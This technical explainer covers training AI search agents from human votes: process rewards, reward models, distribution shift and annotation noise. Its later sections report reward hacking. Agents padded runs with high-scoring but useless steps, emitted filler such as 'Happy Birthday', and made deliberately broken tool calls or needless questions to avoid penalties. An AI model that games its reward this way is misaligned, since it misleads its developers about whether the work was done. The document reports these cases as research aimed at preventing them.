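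KTO treats each output separately, so an upvote always pushes up the probability of the upvoted output. That probability can still fall, because all outputs share the same model and an update for one changes the others. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if the learning rate is too high, the implied rewards of good and bad outputs can both fall. Whatever the method, developers can watch for this problem by tracking the probability of approved outputs during training, since the loss alone would not reveal it.

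### Whether to skip the reward model

The Qwen Team had enough data to train a reward model but decided against it, arguing that what users want is too varied and loosely specified for a fixed model to represent accurately. The reward model would only approximate those wants, which makes reward hacking more likely as the agent grows stronger. Direct fine-tuning avoids this danger because the agent trains on recorded responses with fixed labels and cannot search for new outputs that exploit the scorer's errors.

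The drawback of this method is that existing votes cannot be used to score new outputs. Suppose fine-tuning stops the drug agent from relying on press releases, but it starts relying on patient forums instead. A reward model might give the new behaviour a low score at once, while direct fine-tuning cannot correct it until readers notice it. Old votes also cannot be used to choose the best of eight new reports.

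A model fine-tuned with *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) can in principle also serve as a reward model, as the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", suggests. A developer can score any new output by comparing its probability under the fine-tuned policy and the reference model. This score has the same weaknesses as other learned scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, points out that DPO depends on the quality and coverage of its preference data and can inherit the data's biases.

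The Qwen Team also used a fixed proxy, Qwen-Plus, to decide which replies counted as approval, and its mistakes ended up in the training labels. The agent never trained against Qwen-Plus in real time, so it could not exploit these mistakes within one round of training. Over many rounds, it could still drift towards responses that users accept without checking.

The argument is therefore strongest against a reward model that stays the same while the agent changes. Elsewhere in *The Verification Horizon*, the team does use automatic checks in reinforcement learning, updating them as the agent finds new ways around them. Direct fine-tuning similarly needs fresh votes on the new agent's work. The team describes a cycle in which each version's conversations train the next, but acknowledges that developers still mostly collect feedback from old logs. A company whose engineers use its assistant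 every day can keep this cycle going. A research platform with votes on 176 queries would run out after the first round, so it would have more reason to train a reward model that can judge the agent's later attempts.

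## Using process rewards in reinforcement learning of search agents

In reinforcement learning, a reward model trained on step votes scores new trajectories as the agent produces them. Success depends on how the step scores are combined with the outcome and whether they stay accurate as the agent changes.

### One training update

In each update, the current policy first attempts the same question several times. A program or a language model then checks each final answer to give the outcome reward, and a reward model or judge scores the steps. *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that search images, using 48 questions per batch and eight runs per question, or 384 trajectories per batch.

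The training program turns these rewards into advantages, GRPO's measure of how much better a run did than its group:

A(i) = [R(i) − mean(R)] / SD(R)

R(i) is the reward of run i, and SD is the group's standard deviation.

Finally, the program adjusts the policy. For each token that the agent wrote, it divides the token's new probability by its probability at the time of writing. It then maximizes this expression, in which ρ is that ratio:

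min[ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A]

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a token in a good run more than 20% more probable does not increase the objective any further, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. The updated policy then attempts new questions, and the cycle repeats.

In this basic version every step of a run shares one advantage. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, gave each step its own:

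A(i, t) = A_outcome(i) + λ × A_process(i, t)

A_process compares the score of step t with the scores of step t in the other runs, and λ sets its weight. Normalizing the two parts separately keeps one from dominating the other just because its scale is larger. The comparison can be unfair for search agents, because one run may open the trial report at its fourth step while another is still refining a query.

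### What a good step earns in a failed run

Suppose a reward model gives a step 0.7. Three common rules treat it identically if the final answer is correct and differently if it is wrong:

| Rule | Correct run | Wrong run |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the step score, and add the outcome reward at the end | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shift: step score + outcome − 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Gate: step score × outcome | 0.7 | 0 |

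Rewarding an agent with the plain score lets it collect reward for sensible-looking steps without ever answering correctly. Gating prevents this, but also discards the information from votes on failed runs. If the drug agent opens the trial report and then misreads the figure, it gets no reward for opening the report. The shift still ranks the steps of a failed run, because a step scored 0.7 loses less than one scored 0.1. However, the agent loses reward at every step, so a long failed run is penalized more than a short one.

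### A group of four runs

The choice of rule can reverse what the agent learns from a correct answer. In this group, three of four runs are correct, and a judge has scored the quality of each correct run's search:

| Run | Outcome | Process score | Outcome-only advantage | Gated reward | Gated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | +0.58 | 0.9 | +1.47 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | +0.58 | 0.5 | +0.29 |
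| C | 1 | 0.2 | +0.58 | 0.2 | −0.59 |
| D | 0 | Not needed | −1.73 | 0 | −1.18 |

With outcome rewards alone, training encourages runs A, B and C equally. With gating, the mean reward is 0.4, so training discourages run C even though its answer was right.

That is desirable when an agent can guess. Run C may have taken the right figure from a search excerpt without opening the trial report, a habit that will fail on harder questions. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows how common such guesses can be. Of its 9,000 training questions, 3,321 required documents missing from the copy of Wikipedia that the agents searched. An agent trained on outcomes still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from memory, and the outcome reward credited the searches in those runs.

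Discouraging run C is a mistake if only the answer matters, or if the judge marked down an unusual but sound route. The penalty also depends on the other runs in the group. If run C were the only correct run of the four, its advantage would be +1.73, no matter how poor its search was.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences between process scores. Four correct runs with process scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 would get advantages from −1.34 to +1.34. The agent would learn nothing from this group under outcome-only training, but under gated training it would learn from differences that may be only noise in the judge's scores.

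### Principle Process Reward

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, used the shift to train text search agents. Their method, Principle Process Reward, has a judge assess each step against written principles, such as whether the query suits the question and whether the agent correctly used what it found. The judge's points, divided by the maximum, give a score between 0 and 1. The reward is then:

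step reward = step score + outcome − 1

The final answer also receives the outcome reward. The −1 subtracts the average step score and the average outcome, each assumed to be about one half.

In one run, the agent was asked whether King Diamond or Bob Marley came from Europe. It sent the word "query" to the search engine, received a page about a Quaker practice, and answered correctly from memory. The judge gave that search 1 point out of 6. Because the answer was right, the step's reward was still positive, at 0.17. A positive reward can still discourage a step, because the team used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In PPO, a second model predicts the reward to come, and the advantage is negative when the actual reward is lower than that prediction.

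#### Results on search questions

The team trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on seven sets of questions. The table shows the average share of answers that matched the reference exactly.

| Training reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, best method | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| Steps judged by standard Qwen3-8B | 32.9% | 34.9% |
| Steps judged by Qwen3-235B | 33.9% | 34.0% |
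| Principle Process Reward | 37.5% | 40.0% |

The larger agent did worse with step rewards from either general-purpose judge than with no step rewards. The method of combining rewards also mattered. On three of the question sets, the 3B agent averaged 49.1% with the shift and 38.4% with plain step scores, while Search-R1, which uses only outcome rewards, averaged 42.9%. The shift changes nothing in correct runs, so the gap between 38.4% and 49.1% comes from how the two rules handle failed runs.

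#### Where the judgements come from

The judge learned from scores rather than votes. It is a copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on about 2,000 trajectories whose steps GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B had scored. The team dropped cases in which the two models' scores differed by more than 0.4, and people reviewed and corrected the rest.

On a separate test with roughly equal numbers of good and bad labels, the judge was right 61.3% of the time, compared with 59.0% for standard Qwen3-8B. That small difference hardly explains the better agents. Xu and colleagues point to how reliably their judge followed the required format. It almost always returned a usable score, while the general-purpose judges did so only about 70% to 90% of the time.

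#### Short runs only

The agents could take only two or three turns, depending on the question set. With the team's settings, the rewards of all later steps simply add up, which would cause problems in long trajectories. Forty steps scored 0.7 would add 28 points in a correct run, compared with 1 point for the answer. In a failed run they would subtract 12 points, whereas giving up after two such steps would subtract only 0.6. A deep research agent would probably need to average the rewards over steps instead of summing them.

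*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which proposes training without a separate step reward model, notes that neither Principle Process Reward nor similar earlier work was tested on questions that take dozens of searches.

### HaPRL and human search traces

*HaPRL* offers more direct evidence that human process data can improve an agent, though the data are records of people's behaviour on images, not votes on web research. Its agents answer questions about large, detailed pictures, some of which require reading a distant sign. They can crop and enlarge a region up to six times before answering.

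One annotator answered 1,104 such questions in a browser that logged mouse movements, pauses and zooms. This took about a minute and a half per question, or 27.6 hours in total. The team condensed each log into a short text listing the regions the person inspected, in order, and what each one showed.

During training, a frozen vision-language model compares the agent's run with the human trace for the same question and scores five things: whether the search follows the right target, whether the views support the answer, whether each view adds information, whether the agent uses the crop tool properly, and whether its reasoning is concise and grounded. The agent does not have to copy the person's route. The weights depend on the type of question, and for general searches, supporting evidence has the largest weight, at 30%. A run's reward is its weighted score if the answer is correct and 0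 if it is wrong, and all the run's steps share the resulting advantage.

#### Accuracy on four models

The team first taught each model by imitation to use the crop tool, then trained one copy on outcomes and another with HaPRL. The table gives average accuracy over six tests.

| Model | Original | After imitation | Outcome-only | HaPRL | Gain over outcome-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.07% | 31.36% | 33.98% | 44.26% | 10.28 |
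| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.02% | 35.61% | 44.30% | 50.42% | 6.12 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 40.17% | 37.17% | 42.95% | 45.43% | 2.48 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42.07% | 38.88% | 41.46% | 47.80% | 6.34 |

HaPRL beat outcome-only training for every model on every test. Part of the largest gain came from recovering lost accuracy, since imitation had lowered that model's accuracy by almost nine points. With a gentler imitation stage that left its accuracy nearly unchanged, outcome-only training reached 43.15% and HaPRL 49.02%. This 5.87-point gain is a fairer estimate of what the process reward contributes.

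Chen, Niu and colleagues also argue that outcome rewards make search worse. On the hardest test, outcome-only training raised accuracy from 6.60% to 8.49%, while the judged quality of the correct searches fell by 8.4%. But those accuracies are only 7 and 9 correct answers out of 106, far too few to establish a decline in search quality. Averaged over all six tests, search quality hardly changed.

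#### A better start for later training

In another experiment, the team trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 400 questions with either outcome rewards only or HaPRL, then on 600 more with outcome rewards only. The second stage added 0.91 points after outcome-only training and 6.13 points after HaPRL. Over three repetitions, the average gains were 0.88 and 5.83 points.

The figure of 6.13 may be slightly too high. The paper reports two HaPRL runs, one with a single pass through 400 questions and one with three passes. Their scores are identical on five of the six tests but are 44.12% and 48.12% on the sixth, which looks like a misprint. If the higher score is right for both runs, the gain is 5.46 points, still about six times the gain after outcome-only training.

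The agent that used human traces for 400 questions and then outcomes for 600 reached 42.76%, close to the 43.09% reached by one that used human traces for 1,000 questions, with three passes through the data. This matters for anyone with few human judgements. Human process data may be most valuable early in training, when they steer the agent toward a sound way of searching that cheaper outcome rewards can then refine.

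#### Without the human trace

Most of the gain disappeared when the judge scored the same five criteria without seeing a human trace. The team also tried cheaper references:

| What the process reward uses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (outcome-only) | 33.98% |
| A bonus for each crop of a new region | 35.72% |
| The judge's criteria alone | 36.41% |
| The final region the person marked as evidence | 38.61% |
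| A search path written by a model that knew the answer | 39.85% |
| The full human trace | 44.26% |

The criteria alone kept 2.43 of the 10.28 points. The model-written path kept 5.87 without human labour. According to the team, human traces work better because they include dead ends, which help the judge tell reasonable exploration from pointless repetition.

Marking only the final region takes about ten seconds per question, or roughly three hours in total, and kept 4.63 points. For web search, annotators could similarly highlight the sentence in a source that supports the answer. In the drug example, this would be the line of the results table that gives 0.4 days.

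The traces must also match the question. When the team gave the judge traces from other questions, accuracy fell to 28.63%, below the accuracy of outcome-only training. Disturbing 10% of the recorded pauses and movements lowered accuracy by only 2.52 points. All of these comparisons use the 4B model with the weaker imitation stage, so the differences might be smaller from a better starting point.

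### Outcome rewards are hard to beat

Process rewards do not always help text search agents. Zhao, Ding and colleagues compared an outcome-only method with three ways of computing step credit without human labels, using the same data and software. Outcome-only training had the best average accuracy in three of the five combinations of model and tool format.

Each form of step credit also encouraged a particular habit in the agent. One method rewarded every step that raised the model's probability of the correct answer. Its agent averaged 3 searches per question, the most of the four, and 40% of the documents it retrieved were repeats. Another method gave more credit to steps near the end of a run. Its agent wrote better queries but averaged only 1.67 searches, because shorter runs put every step closer to the end.

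Adding the missing documents to the agents' copy of Wikipedia improved accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between training methods. A developer should check that the search tool can find the evidence before paying for step votes. But the questions rarely required more than eight searches, so the study provides little evidence about long research tasks, where crediting individual steps should matter most.

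In Zhao, Cao and Hu's study of video editing, step rewards that faded out during training raised the score from 0.201 to 0.293 on long tasks, which averaged more than 60 turns. On three shorter kinds of task, the average score barely changed, from 0.559 to 0.568. Before training, runs on the long tasks also had the most even mix of good and bad steps, and giving every step the same credit is least accurate when the mix is even.

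### When the agent outgrows the votes

People vote on trajectories from one version of the agent. Training then changes the agent, and the reward model has to score new kinds of behaviour that no one has voted on, a problem called distribution shift. For example, the drug agent might stop citing press releases and start citing other AI-written summaries, which no voter had seen it do.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more votes on the old agent's outputs do not necessarily solve this. When a reward model cannot represent human judgement perfectly, the parameters that fit the old outputs best are generally not the ones that fit the new outputs best.

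#### Reweighting old votes

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model during training, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the policy writes now. For a comparison between outputs A and B, the weight is:

w = [π_now(A) × π_now(B)] / [π_old(A) × π_old(B)]

The team also replaces the reference model with the latest policy at each retraining, so that the penalty for drifting is measured from that policy. In summarization tests with a large reward model standing in for human judges, a small model trained this way beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time without new labels, compared with 62.9% for standard training.

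Much of the benefit may come from moving the reference model. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

Reweighting is also harder for long trajectories. If training makes each of 2,000 tokens 1% more probable, the trajectory's weight is about 439 million, and a few votes would outweigh all the others. Ackermann and colleagues avoided extreme weights by raising each weight to the power of 0.001, which would turn 439 million into 1.02. A correction that weak might do very little for a search trajectory. Reweighting also requires the old policy's probabilities, which developers do not have for commercial agents.

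#### Collecting fresh votes

The more reliable solution is to collect votes on the new agent's work. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes methods that update the reward model along with the policy, but concludes that human preference data remain necessary because self-generated rewards often fail. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), each training iteration uses examples with human feedback to update a model that predicts process rewards, then uses that model to score the rest of the data.

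Cursor, a company that makes a coding editor, turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a retrained version of its coding agent about every five hours, so nearly all the data come from the current model. In one comparison, users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often. The rewards come from users' behaviour rather than from votes, and they depend on a very large number of users.

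A research platform with a few hundred votes cannot do this. It could instead collect votes in a few rounds, on new trajectories that the reward model rates highly but that reached a wrong answer. Lightman and colleagues chose solutions for their annotators in much the same way.

### Steps that score well and achieve little

Fresh votes also help against reward hacking, which Zhao, Cao and Hu observed when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. A language model scored each step, and λ was 0.5.

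| Training | Overall score | Tool calls per run | Runs that hit a limit before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Step rewards throughout | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Step rewards, fading to zero | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With constant step rewards, the agent kept inspecting the footage and reasoning about it, which the judge scored highly, but often failed to deliver a trailer. The step reward kept rising while the outcome got worse. Fading λ to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50 prevented most of this. The researchers chose that period after seeing when the first run went wrong, so another task would need its own schedule. Still, the result agrees with the two-stage experiment in *HaPRL*. Both agents did well with process rewards early and outcome rewards later.

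#### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking with a reward model trained on PRM800K, the math dataset with human step labels. They trace much of the problem to summing rewards. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own reward plus all later rewards, so every extra step with a positive score increases the credit given to earlier steps.

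Their alternative credits a step with the lowest reward from that point on, and gives zero to everything after the worst step. Here is an invented version of the drug run in which relying on the press release scores −0.5:

| Step | Reward | Credit by summing | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the research | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| Searches for the drug | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Relies on the press release | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
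| Opens the trial report | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards gives even the bad step positive credit before the run is compared with others. If the agent restated its plan at the start and earned another 0.9, the run's total would rise from 1.9 to 2.8. Under the minimum rule, the run's score would stay at −0.5, so the agent would gain nothing by padding.

In practice, the team multiplies each reward r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), then sums the results as usual. The weights add up to 1 across the run, and when T is 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the step with the lowest reward.

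When the step rewards were summed, training collapsed after about 25 updates. The agent learned to write introductory thoughts, which scored well, without solving the problem. With the minimum step reward instead of the sum, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.3% on five mathematics tests, compared with 48.3% for training on correct answers alone. It also needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

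The minimum is less suitable for search. It penalizes the sensible plan for the press release and gives no credit for opening the trial report, the step that corrects the mistake. An agent trained this way might learn to avoid mistakes but not to recover from them, and nobody has shown that the rule works for long web searches.

#### Hacks that remained

The minimum rule delayed hacking but did not stop it. After about 270 updates, the agent began to give empty or irrelevant responses, such as "Happy Birthday". The reward model scored these highly because it based each score only on the text up to that step, which did not show that no solution would follow. With a different baseline for the advantages, the agent put its whole solution into one very long step.

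Supplying correct answers for a tenth of the training problems kept training stable and raised the average score to 53.3%. Nearly all of that rise came from one test, which appears to have only 40 questions, so the stability is the more convincing benefit. Developers of deep research agents could also mix questions with known answers into training, even if most of their questions have none.

Signals from real users do not prevent reward hacking either. According to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's report, the coding agent made broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and asked unnecessary questions to put off risky edits.

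#### Rules against padding in search

Several 2026 designs for search agents use explicit rules to stop agents from gaining reward through unnecessary searches. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a bonus for search effort only if the answer earns some credit, and it caps the bonus and penalizes repetition. *SAAS* (2026) penalizes surplus searches only in runs with fully correct answers. If the correct run with the fewest searches used four, a correct run with seven is penalized for three. Failed runs get no penalty for extra searches, so the agent has no reason to give up early on a hard question.

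*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) rewards only progress:

step reward = Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

Φ is an estimate of how useful the agent's collected facts are. Over a whole run, the step-to-step changes in Φ add up to its final value minus its starting value, however many steps the agent takes. Repeating a search adds nothing to Φ and so earns no reward, and a separate penalty makes the total reward for that step negative. The method also splits the reward for a new fact between the step that states it and the search that found it.

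A developer could apply the same idea to votes by asking readers whether a step added anything new. The reward model could then learn to score a restated plan near zero, even if readers would upvote it if they saw it alone.

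## Random error and disagreement in votes

Every training method described so far uses recorded votes, some of which are wrong. Label noise is the difference between the recorded vote and the judgement it was meant to measure. It arises because people make careless mistakes, have different tastes, and sometimes lack the knowledge to judge.

### Slips, tastes and missing knowledge

A slip is a vote that the same person would not repeat. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chat assistants that remember their users, ten people compared pairs of answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

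If each judgement independently departs from a person's settled preference with probability e, two judgements match with probability (1 − e)² + e². A match rate of 68% then implies that about 20% of judgements are slips. The same formula gives 15% for "much better" and 29% for "slightly better". These figures are rough because the sample was small and a second answer of "about the same" counted as a mismatch. If 20% of votes are slips, a reward model that predicted everyone's settled preferences perfectly would still match only 80% of the votes.

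Random error may affect how people judge a passage more than where they mark its boundaries. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) compared annotations that one expert made months apart on the same three Sumerian myths. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but labelled the segments differently.

In a table of votes, disagreements caused by taste look the same as random errors, but people voting by taste would vote the same way again. One reader of the drug report may always want a list of side effects, while another always finds it a distraction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes splitting the variation in votes into one part from inconsistent annotators and another from consistent annotators who disagree. To measure these parts, developers need some people to vote on the same item twice.

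Missing knowledge is harder to detect. Readers who overlook the misread figure at step 5 of the drug trajectory will probably approve the step, and approve it again a week later. Agreement between them would then be high because they all missed the same error.

Golden questions, which have known answers, can reveal such blind spots. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses them to check annotators' effort. In its simplest model, an annotator either judges carefully or votes at random. Since random votes between two options are right half the time, an error rate of 20% would mean that 40% of votes were random. A golden question based on the misread figure would also catch careful annotators who don't open the source.

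### Why downvotes suffer most

Errors do the most damage to whichever kind of vote is rarer. Suppose 10% of steps are bad and annotators err 10% of the time, whether the step is good or bad. For 1,000 steps, the expected votes are:

| | Upvotes | Downvotes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 good steps | 810 | 90 |
| 100 bad steps | 10 | 90 |

Half of the downvotes are on good steps, but only 1.2% of the upvotes are on bad ones. If annotators erred 20% of the time, 69% of the downvotes would be wrong.

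In *Deep Research Comparator*, 216 of the 1,284 step votes were downvotes. If its annotators also erred 10% of the time in both directions, about 117 of those downvotes would be mistakes. Nobody has measured the real number, but it may well be lower, because voting was optional and people who bother to downvote a step have usually noticed a problem.

A reward model can still learn from such votes if it has enough of them. In the example above, readers downvote 90% of bad steps and only 10% of good ones, so a model trained on many similar steps can learn to distinguish the two. Mistaken downvotes are most dangerous when training treats every downvote as correct, as direct fine-tuning does. Giving downvotes three to five times the weight of upvotes, to balance their numbers, gives the mistaken ones the same extra weight.

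### Asking more than one person

The simplest remedy is to have three annotators vote on each step and take the majority. If each errs 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If annotators make errors independently, each on 20% of votes, taking the majority vote of three annotators lowers the error rate to 10.4% but triples the annotation cost. With five annotators, the error rate falls to 5.8%. A budget of 1,284 votes would cover only 428 steps at three votes each, so the reward model would be trained on a less varied set of steps.

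When downvotes are rare, getting second opinions only on downvoted steps takes fewer votes than getting them on every step. In the example with 1,000 steps and 10% error, two more people would vote on each of the 180 downvoted steps, and a downvote would stand if at least one of them agreed. About 89 correct downvotes and 17 mistaken ones would remain, so the share of mistakes would fall from 50% to 16%. This takes 1,360 votes in total, compared with 3,000 for three votes on every step. This method still misses the ten bad steps that the first voter approved.

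These calculations all assume that voters make errors independently. Three readers who haven't opened the trial report will all miss the misread figure, and adding a hundred more such readers would not help. Paying one expert, or displaying the relevant line of the report next to the step, would be a better use of the money.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each person is without knowing the correct answers. It works as follows:

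1. Start with a rough guess at the correct label for each step, such as the majority vote.
2. Treating those guesses as correct, count how often each annotator downvotes good steps and how often they downvote bad ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each step is bad.
4. Repeat the second and third stages until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the current estimate is that 20% of steps are bad. Annotator A downvotes 90% of bad steps and 5% of good ones, while B and C each downvote 60% of bad steps and 30% of good ones. A downvotes a step, and B and C upvote it. The two explanations have these weights:

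bad step: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288

good step: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0196

The probability that the step is bad is 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0196), or about 60%, so A's vote outweighs the other two.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this method to choices between whole chat answers. In a dataset with 227 annotators, the average reliability was 0.646 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some annotators scored below 0.4, mostly because they had judged too few items for a stable estimate. The method classified 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging, and the team dropped the ties from training.

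DPO training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct worked better when the remaining pairs were weighted by how much reliable annotators agreed. The model's win rate against a reference model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The same change slightly lowered a Qwen model's win rate, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Both models improved on a second benchmark that corrects for answer length.

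Dawid and Skene's method may be more useful when annotators miss problems than when they raise false alarms. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven votes per item. The method was six to seven points more accurate than majority voting, and about nine to eleven points more accurate when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. People who read search trajectories probably also miss problems more often than they raise false alarms, since a bad step is easy to overlook.

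The method needs several votes on the same items, annotators who have each judged many items, and an identifier for each annotator. *Deep Research Comparator* collected its votes anonymously, and most of its trajectories had a single reader, so the method cannot be applied to them. Huang and colleagues also tried the method on a dataset without identifiers, treating each position in the list of votes as if it were one annotator. Training still improved in most cases, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from dropping contested pairs rather than from knowing which annotators are reliable.

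### Correcting the loss

If each step has only one vote, developers can't identify the mistaken votes, but they can change the loss to allow for them.

#### A known flip rate

Suppose random error reverses a fraction ε of the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction for DPO, which also works for the loss on single votes:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(vote) − ε × loss(opposite vote)] / (1 − 2ε)

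The corrected loss equals, on average over the random flips, the loss that the correct votes would have given. For step 3, the reward model predicted a 0.6 chance of an upvote, so the loss was 0.916 for the downvote it received and would have been 0.511 for an upvote. With ε at 0.2, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.916 − 0.2 × 0.511) / 0.6 = 1.05.

The correction therefore makes every vote count more, including the wrong ones, and relies on these exaggerations cancelling out over many votes. As ε approaches 0.5, the denominator approaches zero and the correction stops working, because votes that are wrong half the time contain no information.

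The developer also has to know the error rate ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%, while *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 20% to 40%. The developer could estimate ε with golden questions. Step votes would need separate error rates for good and bad steps if readers overlook bad steps more often than they reject good ones.

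#### Soft labels

A soft label is a training target between 0 and 1. If two of three readers upvote a step, the target is 2/3, and the reward model has its lowest loss when it predicts 2/3. Soft labels preserve the readers' disagreement, which a majority vote discards. With only one vote per step, a developer can soften every label equally, for example to 0.9 for an upvote and 0.1 for a downvote. This discourages extreme predictions but doesn't distinguish doubtful votes from clear ones.

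Soft labels can also account for votes placed on the wrong step. *SCAN* (2025) uses them for the steps just before a marked error in mathematical solutions, because its automatic labeling tends to mark errors too late. Readers may also mark errors too late when they notice a bad search only after the agent has built on its results.

#### Noise-robust losses

An ordinary preference loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model confidently ranks in the wrong order, and many of these are mistaken votes. Wang and colleagues propose a loss that largely ignores them:

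loss = −ln[(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)]

Δ is the score of the preferred output minus the score of the other one, and a = ε/(1 − ε). With a at zero, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows how strongly one vote changes the score difference when ε is 0.2:

| Δ before the update | Ordinary loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (model agrees with the vote) | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0 (model is undecided) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
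| −2 (model disagrees) | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| −6 (model strongly disagrees) | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The developer needs only an upper limit for ε, because Wang and colleagues prove that the loss still leads to the right model if the true rate is lower than assumed. However, like KTO, the loss gives less weight to correct votes that contradict a mistake the model is confident in.

The loss also depends on errors being random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped votes according to answer length and found that Dr.DPO, another noise-robust loss, did worse than plain DPO when 20% or more of the votes were flipped. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a flip probability for each comparison from its content, which could in principle capture such patterns.

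#### Letting the reward model overrule votes

A reward model can also help find mistakes in its own training data. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on two public datasets of human preferences and reversed the 20% to 25% of labels it disagreed with. Training with DPO then gave better results on the changed labels than on the original ones.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, did something similar for individual steps in mathematics. Whenever the model's score differed from a step's label by more than a set amount, they replaced the label with the score, then retrained the model and repeated the process. This raised the average F1 score on an error-finding test, which balances accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, from 44.3 to 57.4. Their labels came from an automatic method, and they had already filtered out one common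 type of mistake.

This is risky when votes are optional. A reward model trained mostly on upvotes predicts an upvote for almost everything, so it could override the rare, correct downvotes that a developer most needs.

### How much noise training tolerates

Wang and colleagues tested several of these losses by randomly flipping labels in public preference datasets, which already contained some errors. The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-3B on dialogue. GPT-5 compared each method's answers with those of the model before preference training. The reward models chose the best of 20 answers, while DPO trained the model itself.

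| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ordinary loss | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Reward model, softened labels | 80.7% | 76.1% | 70.1% |
| Reward model, corrected for flip rate | 79.9% | 78.3% | 72.4% |
| Reward model, robust loss | 81.4% | 78.9% | 72.6% |
| DPO, ordinary loss | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO, softened labels | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% |
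| DPO, corrected for flip rate | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| DPO, robust loss | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the ordinary reward model's score by less than two points and ordinary DPO's by five. Changing the loss helped DPO a lot but made little difference to the reward models in this test. Softening every label equally hardly helped either. The team tuned the settings of the competing methods, so a developer who has to guess the flip rate may get worse results. In *TLRS-DPO* (2026), flipping the same share of labels reduced plain DPO's performance on a chat benchmark by 8.7% and the performance of three modified versions by 2.9% to 5.4%.

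How much noise is tolerable also depends on how clear the choices are. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved for a simplified model that training can withstand random flips up to a limit just below 50%. The gap between that limit and 50% shrinks in proportion to √(ln N / N), where N is the number of preferences. Going from 100 preferences to 10,000 shrinks the gap to about a seventh of its size. The gap is wider when the preferred and rejected examples are harder to tell apart, so training on votes about subtle differences needs much more data.

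A formula in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that flipped labels disturb training more on obvious steps than on doubtful ones. For a step that the model correctly rates as 99% likely to be good, a 10% flip rate makes the average squared slope of the loss about ten times larger. For a step that is equally likely to be good or bad, flips don't change this average.

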